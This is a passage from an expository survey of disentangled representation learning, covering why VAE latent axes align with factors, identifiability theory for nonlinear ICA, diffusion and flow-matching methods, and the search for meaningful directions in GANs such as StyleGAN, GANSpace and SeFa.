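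In the sweeps of the photographs, Lang and colleagues identified dimensions for sex, head direction and background, but another dimension changed skin tone and illumination together. That dimension is entangled, because the same person can stand in bright or dim light.

### Why the axes line up with factors

Neither the reconstruction term nor the normal distribution *p*(*z*) favours particular axes, because a standard normal distribution is the same after any rotation and the decoder can undo a rotation of the latent vectors. If the encoder could add noise of any shape, rotating all the latent vectors in this way would therefore leave the objective unchanged. Yet the latent dimensions of VAEs often line up with sensible factors.

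The explanation is that the encoder adds separate noise to each dimension, a choice researchers had made mainly for convenience. The noise therefore has a diagonal covariance matrix, so the encoder can make one dimension more precise than another but can't correlate their noise. Burgess and colleagues suggested that this restriction aligns the dimensions with factors, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out the argument mathematically.

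Suppose that changing the mouth opening by 1 changes the picture by a squared pixel difference of 16, summed over the pixels. The same change in head width gives a squared difference of only 1, and the two changes affect different pixels. Noise in generator A's controls then adds an average error of

16σ*ₐ*² + 1σ*_b*².

When the noise is small, the penalty depends on it almost entirely through −ln σ*ₐ*² − ln σ*_b*², so a fixed penalty means a fixed product σ*ₐ*σ*_b*. If this product is 0.01, the error is smallest when the mouth control has less noise than the head control, with σ*ₐ* = 0.05 and σ*_b* = 0.2. The error is then 16 × 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.08.

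In B, each control moves both the mouth and the head, so a change of 1 in either control gives a squared difference of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Neither control is less important than the other, so neither is a better place to put most of the noise. The best choice is σ = 0.1 for both, with an error of 0.17. At the same penalty, A reproduces pictures more accurately, so training favours it.

| Squared pixel difference: mouth / head | Error in A | Error in B |
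|---|---|---|
| 16 / 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 4 / 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Let *cⱼ* be the change in the picture per unit of dimension *j*. With the best choice of noise, the error is proportional to a power of the product of the lengths ‖*cⱼ*‖. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the volume these vectors span, and for a given volume the product of the lengths is smallest when the vectors are at right angles. Training the VAE therefore favors dimensions whose effects on the pixels are at right angles. For a nonlinear decoder, this applies locally, around each picture.

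The proof assumes that each dimension either carries information with little noise or is switched off. Rolínek and colleagues checked this on five datasets. On each, the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training.

They also tested the explanation by allowing the noise in an otherwise similar β-VAE to be correlated between dimensions, which should remove the model's preference for particular axes. The table gives their disentanglement score, which resembles MIG but uses prediction accuracy in place of mutual information.

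| Dataset | β-VAE, separate noise | β-VAE, correlated noise allowed | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Two factors, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two factors, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most or all of β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The dSprites score is low even with separate noise, so the restriction helps but does not solve the problem.

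### When the explanation predicts failure

The second row of the worked example shows one failure. If mouth and head affect the picture equally, A and B have the same error, so training favors neither. Rolínek and colleagues confirmed this with the linear dataset. When its two factors had equal scale, the average score was only 0.51, and repeated runs gave arbitrary rotations. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and stretching it by 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

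Equal effects are common in practice. A small shape's horizontal and vertical positions usually affect the pixels about equally. In the capacity test by Burgess and colleagues, the network always divided its early capacity equally between them. This may explain the diagonal sliders that one participant found in the study by Ross and colleagues.

Another failure occurs when separate factors change the same pixels in similar ways. Skin tone and lighting both brighten or darken a face, so their effects are far from orthogonal. Orthogonal dimensions must then mix the two, for example with one dimension for their shared effect and another for what remains. Lang and colleagues found a dimension that changed both skin tone and lighting, which is consistent with this, although they did not test the cause.

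Rolínek and colleagues conclude that VAEs pick out sources of variance, much like PCA, rather than independent factors. Adding a penalty on total correlation is therefore reasonable, and it can help when variance does not favor particular axes. If the factors are normally distributed and have equal effects at right angles, neither variance nor the penalty distinguishes A from B.

### Adding a bottleneck to InfoGAN

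VAEs tend to draw blurry pictures, while GANs draw sharp ones but have no limit on the information in their codes. IB-GAN combines the two approaches. It first turns the random input *z* into an intermediate vector *r* by adding separate noise to each dimension, as a VAE's encoder does, and then draws the picture from *r*. Training rewards the network for making *z* recoverable from the picture, as in InfoGAN, and also applies a penalty of

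β *D*_KL(*e*(*r* | *z*) ‖ *m*(*r*)),

where *e*(*r* | *z*) is the distribution of *r* for a given input and *m*(*r*) is a standard normal distribution. With β = 0, the method is essentially InfoGAN. If β is too high, *r* carries no information about *z*.

On dSprites, Jeon and colleagues obtained an average FactorVAE score of 0.80, against 0.61 for InfoGAN and 0.40 for an ordinary GAN. The best value of β was 0.141 for dSprites and 0.071 for a coloured version of it. They chose these values by comparing scores, which requires the true factors, so the results depend on labels for tuning even though the method learns without them.

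On the celebrity photographs, its pictures were far more realistic than those of the VAEs. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was 7.4, compared with 131 for β-VAE and 9.3 for InfoGAN (lower is better). Its printed sweeps show head direction, gender and skin tone changing separately, but there is no numerical test of separation on these photographs.

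### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model turns noise into a picture step by step and has no short latent vector of its own. Researchers who want separate controls therefore add an encoder that converts a picture into several tokens, small vectors that are each meant to represent one factor. The generator uses these tokens through cross-attention, in which each region of the picture depends on some tokens more than others.

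EncDiff, the diffusion autoencoder that Rasal and colleagues started from, has no penalty for entanglement. Its cross-attention and encoder structure are enough to give high disentanglement scores on some datasets, but not reliably. Rasal and colleagues trained a small version 25 times on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with one object in a room, changing only the random starting point. The runs ended with similar picture quality but very different disentanglement. In the runs with worse disentanglement, picture quality had improved quickly before the factors separated.

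Rasal and colleagues suspected the skip connections, which carry detail from early layers of the generator to late ones and let it rely less on the tokens. Removing them improved disentanglement but made the pictures much worse, so the team instead added adjustable gates that start almost closed. They also restricted training to a narrower range of noise levels at first, then widened it.

On Shapes3D, the full method with ten tokens reached a DCI disentanglement score of 0.93, about the same score as changing only how the loss weights different noise levels. Its main benefit was more consistent results between runs, as the standard deviation, averaged over three scores, fell from 0.078 to 0.039.

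Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity that carries a noise sample *z*₀ to an encoded picture *z*₁ along a straight line, so its target is simply *z*₁ − *z*₀. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, divide the predicted velocity *v* among the tokens. At each location, token *i* receives a share *Aᵢ*, and the shares add up to 1. If α*ᵢ* is the list of all the values of *Aᵢv*, the extra penalty is the average over pairs of tokens of

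(α*ᵢ* · α*ⱼ* / (‖α*ᵢ*‖ ‖α*ⱼ*‖))².

Because the shares are never negative, the penalty can be zero only if no two tokens affect the same location. It therefore favours tokens that affect different regions. This suits the colours of a wall and a floor, but an object's shape and colour occupy the same region and still need separate controls.

The results partly fit this concern. On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered scenes with seven factors, removing the penalty lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.71 to 0.64. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler way of supplying the tokens lowered it to 0.44. Most of the separation therefore seems to come from how the tokens enter the generator.

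The next table compares DCI disentanglement on three common datasets. Cars3D contains rendered cars with three factors.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| EncDiff, figures given by Chi and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| EncDiff, rerun by Rasal and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Rasal and colleagues, 20 tokens | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
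| Chi and colleagues, 20 tokens | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

The progress since the VAEs is large, especially on MPI3D-toy. Differences between the recent methods are less certain, because the two groups used different encoders and calculated the scores from different kinds of latent vectors. Much of the improvement may come from larger, better generators and pretrained components rather than from a better principle for separating factors.

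Adding tokens can raise *D* without making control simpler. When Chi and colleagues increased the number of tokens from 10 to 30 on MPI3D-toy, *D* rose from 0.65 to 0.76, but completeness fell from 0.61 to 0.57. Information about each factor was more spread out across the tokens, so changing one factor in an image might require editing several of them.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

Nearly all the high scores come from synthetic scenes whose factors vary independently. Photographs have no complete list of factors, and the factors people label are often correlated.

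Chi and colleagues provide some of the best numbers for photographs, using attribute labels for the celebrity faces. For each attribute they evaluated, they measured how much better the best latent coordinate predicts it than the second-best does, then added up these gaps. Their flow-matching method scored 0.91, against 0.64 for EncDiff and 0.14 for FactorVAE. DyGA, another recent diffusion method, also scored 0.91, so flow matching had no clear advantage on this score. Their method also produced the most realistic pictures of the methods tested, with an FID of 7.8, compared with 12.1 for DyGA and 96.3 for FactorVAE.

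However, this score measures how well the factors can be read from the representation, not whether changing the representation controls them. To test control, Chi and colleagues swapped single tokens between images, and they describe results for Shapes3D and MPI3D-toy. The experiments on photographs by Rasal and colleagues instead test whether the network can divide a scene into its objects.

Someone could fairly easily run the missing experiment by swapping one token at a time between many pairs of faces and checking every labelled attribute, much as Barami and colleagues did for video. That would show, for example, whether swapping in a token for glasses also made people look older.

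## Why data alone cannot identify the true factors

A training method can't determine the factors behind a set of pictures from the pictures alone, even with unlimited data, because generators with different controls can produce exactly the same pictures. It needs a further assumption about the factors or about how they affect the picture. Researchers call factors identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions are enough to recover them, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. (The rescaling may be uneven, so that equal steps of a control give unequal changes in the picture.)

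### The rotation argument

The simplest case is a generator *g* whose latent vector *z* follows a standard normal distribution, as in most VAEs and many GANs.

1. The probability density of *z* is proportional to *e*^(−‖*z*‖²/2), so it depends only on the length of *z*.
2. A rotation *R* changes a vector's direction but not its length. The rotated vector *Rz* therefore has exactly the same distribution as *z*.
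3. Define a second generator, *g*′(*z*) = *g*(*R*⁻¹*z*), which undoes the rotation and then draws the picture as *g* would.
4. If we give *g*′ the vector *Rz*, it draws *g*(*R*⁻¹*Rz*) = *g*(*z*), the same picture that *g* draws from *z*. Since *Rz* and *z* are equally likely, the two generators produce every picture equally often.
5. Their sweeps differ, because moving one coordinate of *g*′ moves several coordinates of *g* at once.

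With two factors and a turn of 45°, *g*′ is toy generator B, whose controls each change both the mouth and the head.

Suppose *g* generated the pictures in one dataset and *g*′ generated those in another. The datasets have the same distribution, so a method that uses only the pictures has no basis for giving different answers for the two, and any single answer is wrong for at least one dataset.

This problem is much older than deep learning. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace it to factor analysis, a classical statistical method that explains observed variables as weighted sums of hidden ones. If the variables are normally distributed, their means and covariances completely determine their distribution. But *n* observed variables have only about *n*²/2 different covariances, too few to determine the *n*² weights.

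### Other independent factors

Rotating independent factors can change their joint distribution. For example, two independent uniform factors, like InfoGAN's uniform codes, fill an upright square, which rotation tilts. When the picture is a weighted sum of the factors and at most one factor is normally distributed, independent component analysis (ICA) can use this difference to recover them. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal directions are the original factors.

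Once the generator can be nonlinear, there are again many solutions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this by reducing the problem to the normal case:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value from a standard normal distribution.
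3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1, which gives the new coordinates the same distributions as the original factors.

For example, let *m* and *w* be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let *a* and *b* be the new controls after a rotation of 45°. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, so are *m* and *w*. Raising *a* to 0.9 corresponds to a normal value of 1.28. Undoing the rotation gives a normal value of 0.91 for both the mouth and the head, which corresponds to 0.82 on the original scale. Changing *a* alone therefore moves both factors, even though *a* and *b* are independent and uniform, just like *m* and *w*.

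A construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 shows how easy it is to produce independent factors. Take people's heights and weights, and replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. We could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Either pair describes everyone completely, and the two numbers in each pair are independent, so we can't use independence to choose between the pairs. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised the idea and showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the generator can be any function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that any observed variable could then count as an independent factor. In a picture, this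 could be the brightness of a single pixel.

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues assumes that:

- there are at least two factors, which are independent and have a probability density
- the method has only separate pictures, without labels, groups or an order in time
- the generator can be any function.

Relaxing the first assumption doesn't remove the problem. Discrete factors have no density, so they violate that assumption. Suppose *m* and *w* are each −1 or 1, and the four resulting faces are equally common. The controls *a* = *m* and *b* = *m* × *w* are also independent and equally often −1 or 1. Since *w* = *a* × *b*, changing *a* alone changes both the mouth and the head. The penalty on total correlation can rule out a 45° mixture of *m* and *w*, but it can't rule out *a* and *b*, because they are independent.

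Despite the theorem, a practical method can succeed if its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others, happens to match the way the pictures arose. A VAE, for instance, favors some axes because its encoder adds separate noise to each dimension. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may well have structure that a suitable bias could exploit.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

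In a 2019 conference paper, Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the biases of existing methods were good enough. They compared six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, a version of it whose capacity rises during training, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latent dimensions. They trained each on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, producing more than 12,000 models. The datasets were dSprites, three versions of it with added colour or noisy backgrounds, Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions.

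The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength could score higher than one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. The researchers conclude that seeds and settings matter more than the method, which is true of the two combined, but on these figures penalty strength alone adds 22 percentage points, less than the method explains. These percentages also depend on the six strengths the researchers chose for each method.

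Variation between runs would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without labels. The team tried to do this using the reconstruction error, the VAE's penalty, the overall objective and the total correlation, but none was consistently related to disentanglement.

They then chose the method and penalty strength on a labeled dataset and reused them elsewhere. The table shows how often a model with the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected one. Guessing would give roughly 50%.

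| Settings tested on | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new random seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

The only high figure requires labels for the dataset in question, and even then it helps to choose settings rather than a particular run.

A penalty can appear to work when it doesn't. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy latent vectors less correlated, as intended, but they also generally made the encoder's means more correlated. Most researchers use these means, without the noise, as the representation.

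The longer 2020 version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reaches the same conclusion about seeds and settings, but it is not an independent replication. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained β-VAE again with ten seeds. On Shapes3D, its DCI disentanglement score averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the older methods are still unreliable. Diffusion autoencoders now score much higher, though they too can vary considerably between runs. The larger change since 2019 is that researchers better understand which extra information or assumptions make the factors identifiable.

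### Labels and pairs

Labels are the most direct remedy. Labelling a face as having an open mouth and an average head rules out a generator that describes it with equal amounts of two mixed controls. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models to find out how many labels are necessary. With 100 labelled pictures (0.01% of dSprites or 0.5% of Cars3D), MIG and DCI disentanglement were usually good enough to pick out the better runs. Using the same labels during training worked even better.

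The labels could also be crude. Rounding each factor to at most five values did little harm, as did replacing 10% of the labels with random ones. Labelling only two factors was somewhat worse, so the researchers recommend labelling more factors roughly instead of fewer factors precisely. A hundred labels are probably enough because the VAE's bias has already ruled out most of the functions that the theorem allows. They would not be enough to choose among all of those functions.

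Pairs of pictures can identify the factors without anyone naming them. If only the mouth changes between two pictures, one control changes in a generator with separate controls, but two change in the rotated version. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs identify independent factors even if nobody knows which factors changed, as long as the number that changed is fixed and known. The pairs must also share factors in combinations that distinguish each factor from the others.

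Their practical method estimates the number of changed factors:

1. Encode both pictures of a pair.
2. For each latent dimension, measure how much the encoder's distributions for the two pictures differ.
3. Treat a dimension as unchanged if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and give both pictures the average of their two distributions.
4. Train the VAE to reconstruct both pictures.

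An averaged dimension can't store anything that differs between the paired pictures, so the model has to store the changed factors in the other dimensions. On five datasets, including images of a real robot arm, these models trained on pairs clearly outperformed 9,000 VAEs trained without them. The researchers could also choose good runs by reconstruction error, without labels.

Neighbouring video frames are a natural source of such pairs if, as Bengio and colleagues suggested, only a few factors change at a time. But the experiment created its pairs by changing known factors, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on ordinary video, where a camera movement can change many factors at once.

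The type of pair also affects what a sweep can show. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes restrictiveness (a control changes only its own factor) from consistency (no other control changes that factor). Pairs in which only the mouth differs guarantee restrictiveness for the mouth control, while pairs that share a mouth opening guarantee consistency. If *m* = *a* + *b* and *w* = *b*, a sweep of *a* looks perfect because only the mouth moves, but *b* also moves the mouth. Checking for consistency therefore requires sweeping the other controls too.

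### Side variables and time

Another approach uses a variable that is recorded with each picture and changes how the factors are distributed, such as the person photographed, the country or the time of day. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the factors must then be independent within each group of pictures that share a value of this variable, which gives many more constraints than independence over the whole dataset.

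Suppose that mouth opening and head width are independent and normally distributed in passport photographs, each with a variance of 1. Concert photographs differ only in that mouth opening has a variance of 4. Controls rotated by 45°, which mix the two factors equally, are uncorrelated in the passport photographs but have a correlation of ±0.6 in the concert photographs, so the mixing can be detected with the second group.

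The general proof compares the probability of the same picture in different groups. If *s*₁, …, *sₙ* are the true factors, then under the proof's assumptions

log *p*_τ(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*) = Σᵢ (λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ) *qᵢ*(*sᵢ*) + a constant.

Here *p*_τ is the distribution of pictures in group τ, λ_τ,ᵢ describes how factor *i* is distributed there, and *qᵢ* is a fixed function of that factor. The generator cancels out of the right-hand side because it is the same in both groups. If there are more groups than factors, and the groups differ enough, these equations determine the *qᵢ*(*sᵢ*) up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can undo.

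The result is a function of each factor, not always the factor itself. If only the variances differ between groups, *qᵢ* is the square of the factor. A mouth more open than average would then get the same value as one more closed by the same amount, which is a serious limitation for someone who wants a slider that opens and closes the mouth.

Patterns over time can help identify the true factors even if every factor changes at every step. Suppose mouth opening and lighting are both normally distributed with variance 1, and the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.2 for mouth opening and 0.9 for lighting. The rotated controls are uncorrelated within a frame, but the covariance between one control now and the other in the previous frame is (0.2 − 0.9)/2 = −0.35. For the true factors, this covariance is zero. This test fails if both factors have the same correlation over time. Later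 proofs cover that case, but only if each factor depends on its own past in a sufficiently non-normal way.

### Restricting the generator

Some methods need only separate, unlabelled pictures, but assume more about how factors affect them.

**Constraints on derivatives.** The derivative of a picture with respect to one factor lists how much each pixel changes when that factor changes slightly. Simon and colleagues assume that the lists for any two factors are at right angles, meaning their dot product is 0. If the lists for mouth and head are at right angles and have lengths 4 and 1, the dot product of the lists for the rotated controls is (16 − 1)/2 = 7.5, so the assumption rules those controls out.

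If both lists have the same length, the rotated lists are also at right angles, so a second assumption is needed. One option is to assume that the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed. Another is to assume that each factor has a limited range and that every combination of values within those ranges is possible. A tilted square fails this condition because one coordinate can reach its extreme only when the other is in the middle. The proof also requires a very smooth generator and excludes some kinds of structure that appear only when several factors change together.

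Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data that met their assumptions, using 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that calculate exact probabilities. The flows fitted the data equally well with and without a penalty for derivatives that weren't at right angles. Flows with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it consistently failed to recover them.

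Simon and colleagues removed β-VAE's bias toward right angles by letting its encoder use more flexible noise. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' earlier experiment on correlated noise. Simon and colleagues present their theory as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It doesn't contradict the 2019 theorem, though, because it applies only to some generators, while the theorem allows any.

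*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) requires the derivatives to be sparse, meaning that each factor affects only part of the observed data. A control that mixes two factors affects everything that either factor affects, so it has fewer zero derivatives.

**Additive decoders.** *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a picture is a sum of separate pictures, one for each object or group of factors. With two factors, a pixel's value is *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂), so the factors do not interact, meaning that changing one never alters the effect of the other. Controls rotated by 45° usually do interact, by an amount equal to (*f*₂″ − *f*₁″)/2, where ″ marks the second derivative. This amount would always be zero if both functions were straight lines, which is why the theorem requires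 them to be sufficiently nonlinear.

The guarantee covers groups of factors, not the factors within each group. For two balls, a model could use a separate pair of latent dimensions for each ball but encode each ball's position along slanted axes. Additivity also fails when one object hides another. When Barin Pacela and colleagues tested an additive decoder on overlapping balls, its average correlation score (MCC) was only 0.38. But MCC measures individual coordinates, so it could be low even if the model had separated the balls.

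**Quantized factors.** *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) uses sharp jumps in how common different factor values are. Suppose slightly open mouths are much rarer than closed ones, and the change occurs abruptly at the same opening for every head width. This jump forms a straight edge in the distribution of the factors, which a smooth generator can bend but can't remove. The paper proves that if every factor has such edges, aligning them with the axes of the learned representation recovers which interval each factor is in, but not its exact position within that interval. The factors need not be independent, and the generator can be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse.

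This seems to conflict with the 2019 theorem, which would provide a mixed alternative whenever the factors are independent. But that alternative first converts each factor to a percentile, and the conversion has a kink wherever the density jumps. The alternative generator would normally have kinks too, and the newer theorem allows only smooth ones. (Networks with ReLU neurons do have kinks, so smoothness is a real restriction.)

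Cliff, a 2025 training method by Barin Pacela and colleagues, estimates the density of each latent dimension. It rewards steep changes in that density at a few values and penalises shifts in where they occur when another dimension changes. On the overlapping balls, its MCC was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for a method that only encourages all combinations of values to occur. On Shapes3D, its DCI disentanglement score was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for β-VAE.

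### What counts as "without supervision"

The answer depends on whether the term refers to human labelling or to any information beyond the separate pictures.

| Approach | Information beyond separate pictures | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A few labels | Factor values for some pictures | The labelled factors |
| Pairs | Which pictures belong together | Each factor |
| Side variable | The group of each picture | A function of each factor, possibly its square |
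| Change over time | The order of the frames | Each factor |
| Derivatives at right angles | None | Each factor |
| Additive decoder | None | Groups of factors |
| Sharp jumps in density | None | The interval each factor is in |

Only the last three are unsupervised in the strict sense of the 2019 theorem. Video needs no annotation, and *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) describes methods based on time as unsupervised, but these methods still use the order of the frames. Side variables are less clear-cut. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers also call them labels, although a camera can record a side variable such as the time of day without anyone knowing what the factors are.

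Labels can also influence a model through tuning, as they did with IB-GAN. Cliff's developers chose its settings for Shapes3D by comparing disentanglement scores, which can't be computed without labels.

### Correlated factors

Simon and colleagues give the example of hair length and gender, which are different properties but vary together. An objective that rewards independence can then score the wrong controls higher. Suppose that mouth opening and head width are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6. Separate controls for them have a total correlation of about 0.22 nats, but controls rotated by 45°, each of which mixes the two properties, have none. A penalty on total correlation is therefore lower for the mixed controls, and more data only makes this difference clearer.

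Some of the newer assumptions avoid this problem because they don't require independent factors. These include additive decoders, sharp jumps, and the version of the right-angle condition in which all combinations are possible. Side variables can help if they explain the correlation, because the factors then only have to be independent within each group they define. The theorem about pairs does assume independent factors, but a pair in which only one of two correlated factors changes would still be informative.

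The requirement that all combinations be possible is weaker than independence, but it can still be hard to meet in practice. Simon and colleagues use the example of altitude and temperature. Mountains are usually cold, but a heated room at high altitude is an exception. If a dataset contained only one such room, the theorem's condition might hold in principle, but a network would have almost nothing to learn from. If two properties always changed together, separate pictures would give no evidence that they were two factors.

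### Whether the factors people name are special

Even a perfect identifiability theorem guarantees recovery only of the factors that meet its assumptions, and people may have different factors in mind. Simon and colleagues discuss a ball on a field, whose position could be described by two distances along the sides of the field or by a distance and direction from the centre. In both cases, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes.

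On a rectangular field, the ball's distances along the sides can take every combination of values, but its distance and direction from the centre cannot, because the ball can go further towards a corner than towards a side. Their theory therefore selects the distances along the sides. On a round field, it selects distance and direction from the centre instead, because these can now take every combination (except at the exact centre, where direction is undefined). The preferred factors depend on where the ball can go, even though the ball and its motion are the same.

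Colour is a harder case for the claim that a meaningful factor is defined partly by having effects at right angles to those of other factors. If a dataset shows a square in every possible colour, the amounts of red, green and blue change separate numbers in each picture, and every combination occurs. Under the theory, the factors would be these three amounts, but most people would rather adjust hue, saturation and brightness. If the software stored hue, saturation and brightness instead, those would probably be the factors. The choice of factors would then depend on the file format rather than on anything physical about coloured squares.

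Even when training runs agree, the factors they find may not be the true ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistency across runs from agreement with the true factors. For example, a network could find the amounts of red, green and blue every time and still lack a control for hue. The paper suggests applying ICA to a trained network's latent vectors, which removes much of the remaining linear ambiguity between runs. Recovering the true factors this way requires additional assumptions about how the data arose.

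A few labels may therefore be useful even when a theorem shows they are unnecessary. They specify which description a person wants the network to learn, such as hue instead of the amounts of red, green and blue.

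## Finding meaningful directions in trained image generators

Many large image generators are trained only to make realistic pictures, with no penalty that encourages their latent dimensions to control separate factors. Each dimension usually mixes many factors, but other directions in the same space may still control just one, as in toy generator B, where turning the axes by 45° separates mouth from head. To use a direction *n*, we replace the latent vector *z* with *z* + α*n* and sweep α. Finding *n* is hard because a space with hundreds of dimensions has too many directions to sweep them all.

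### Early evidence from GANs

In 2015, Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala found that they could do arithmetic with the latent vectors of a GAN trained on faces. They took the average vector of three smiling women, subtracted the average for three women with neutral expressions, and added the average for three neutral men. The generator produced an image of a smiling man from the result. They used averages because single vectors gave unstable results, though averaging three vectors reduces the random differences between faces only by a factor of about 1.7. The method also needs a small amount of labelling, because a person has to pick out the smiling faces.

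*GAN Dissection*, by David Bau and colleagues (2018), looked inside the generator instead. A unit in a convolutional generator produces a grid of activations, much like a CPPN neuron's hidden image. Bau and colleagues enlarged each grid to the size of the picture and marked where the activation was high. They also had a separate network mark the pixels that showed trees, doors and other objects. A unit's match with trees is then

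(area in both regions) / (area in either region),

measured over many pictures. To test whether the matching units actually draw the object, they switched units off or forced them on. Switching off tree units removed trees, and forcing on door units added doors. Clean removal usually took a group of units, so "the tree unit" would be a misleading name for any one of them. The effect also depended on the setting, since the generator would add a door to a wall but not to the sky.

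### StyleGAN's intermediate space

In StyleGAN (Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, 2019), an eight-layer mapping network turns the 512 random numbers in *z* into 512 new numbers, *w*. Each layer of the generator then uses *w* to set the strength of its channels, the grids described above.

Karras and colleagues argued that this helps when the training pictures lack some combinations of factors. Suppose that no training photograph shows a wide head with a closed mouth. The normal distribution of *z* includes every combination of coordinates, so if one coordinate controlled the width of the head and another controlled the mouth, the generator would sometimes draw the missing combination, and the discriminator would reject it. A generator that works directly from *z* therefore has to learn a curved mapping from *z* to the factors, so that no part of the space produces that face. Moving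 through the space in a straight line will then change several factors at once.

The distribution of *w* isn't fixed, so some regions of the space can be empty. The mapping network can therefore handle the curvature, so that factors follow straighter lines in *w*. Training doesn't explicitly require this, but Karras and colleagues found that *w* had a lower perceptual path length than *z* and that attributes were easier to separate with a linear boundary in *w*. A factor that follows a straight line can still involve all 512 coordinates, so finding meaningful directions in *w* also requires a search.

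A third space consists of the channel strengths that linear steps compute from *w*. Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman named it StyleSpace in 2021. In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe it as having thousands of coordinates, one per channel, many with redundant effects. Selected coordinates give local, recognisable edits and scored better on disentanglement and completeness than directions in *w*. To deal with the redundancy, *GeoNaviDiff* uses an existing method that changes each channel in turn and groups those with similar effects on the picture.

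### GANSpace and SeFa

GANSpace (Erik Härkönen and colleagues, 2020) searches with principal component analysis (PCA). For StyleGAN, it works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of random vectors *z* and compute *w* for each.
2. Run PCA on the *w* vectors to find the directions in which they vary most.
3. Sweep *w* along each of these directions, either in every layer of the generator or in only some of them.
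4. Look at the pictures and name the directions that make sense.

Applying a direction to only some layers can separate attributes that it would otherwise change together. Early layers mostly set pose and overall shape, while late ones set colour and texture, so a direction that changes both pose and hair colour may change only hair colour when applied to the late layers. For generators with no intermediate latent vector *w*, GANSpace runs principal component analysis on the activations of an early layer, then uses regression to find latent directions that reproduce each component.

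SeFa (Yujun Shen and Bolei Zhou, 2021) needs no samples. It takes the first linear step of the generator, *y* = *Az* + *b*, where *A* is a weight matrix. Moving *z* by α*n* changes *y* by α*An*, whatever the starting point. SeFa assumes that important directions change *y* the most, so it maximises

‖*An*‖² subject to ‖*n*‖ = 1.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of *A*ᵀ*A*, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning, and a larger eigenvalue means a larger change.

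We can try this on generator B. Suppose that opening the mouth by 1 gives a squared change of 16 in *y*, that widening the head by 1 gives a squared change of 1, and that these changes are at right angles. In terms of B's mixed controls,

*A*ᵀ*A* = [[8.5, 7.5], [7.5, 8.5]].

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. The first moves only the mouth and the second only the head, so SeFa undoes the rotation. PCA on *y* would find the same two directions if *z* follows a standard normal distribution, because *y* then varies most along the directions that *A* stretches most. If mouth and head had equal effects, every direction would be an eigenvector, so neither method could identify the mouth and head directions. Rolínek and colleagues found this failure in VAEs.

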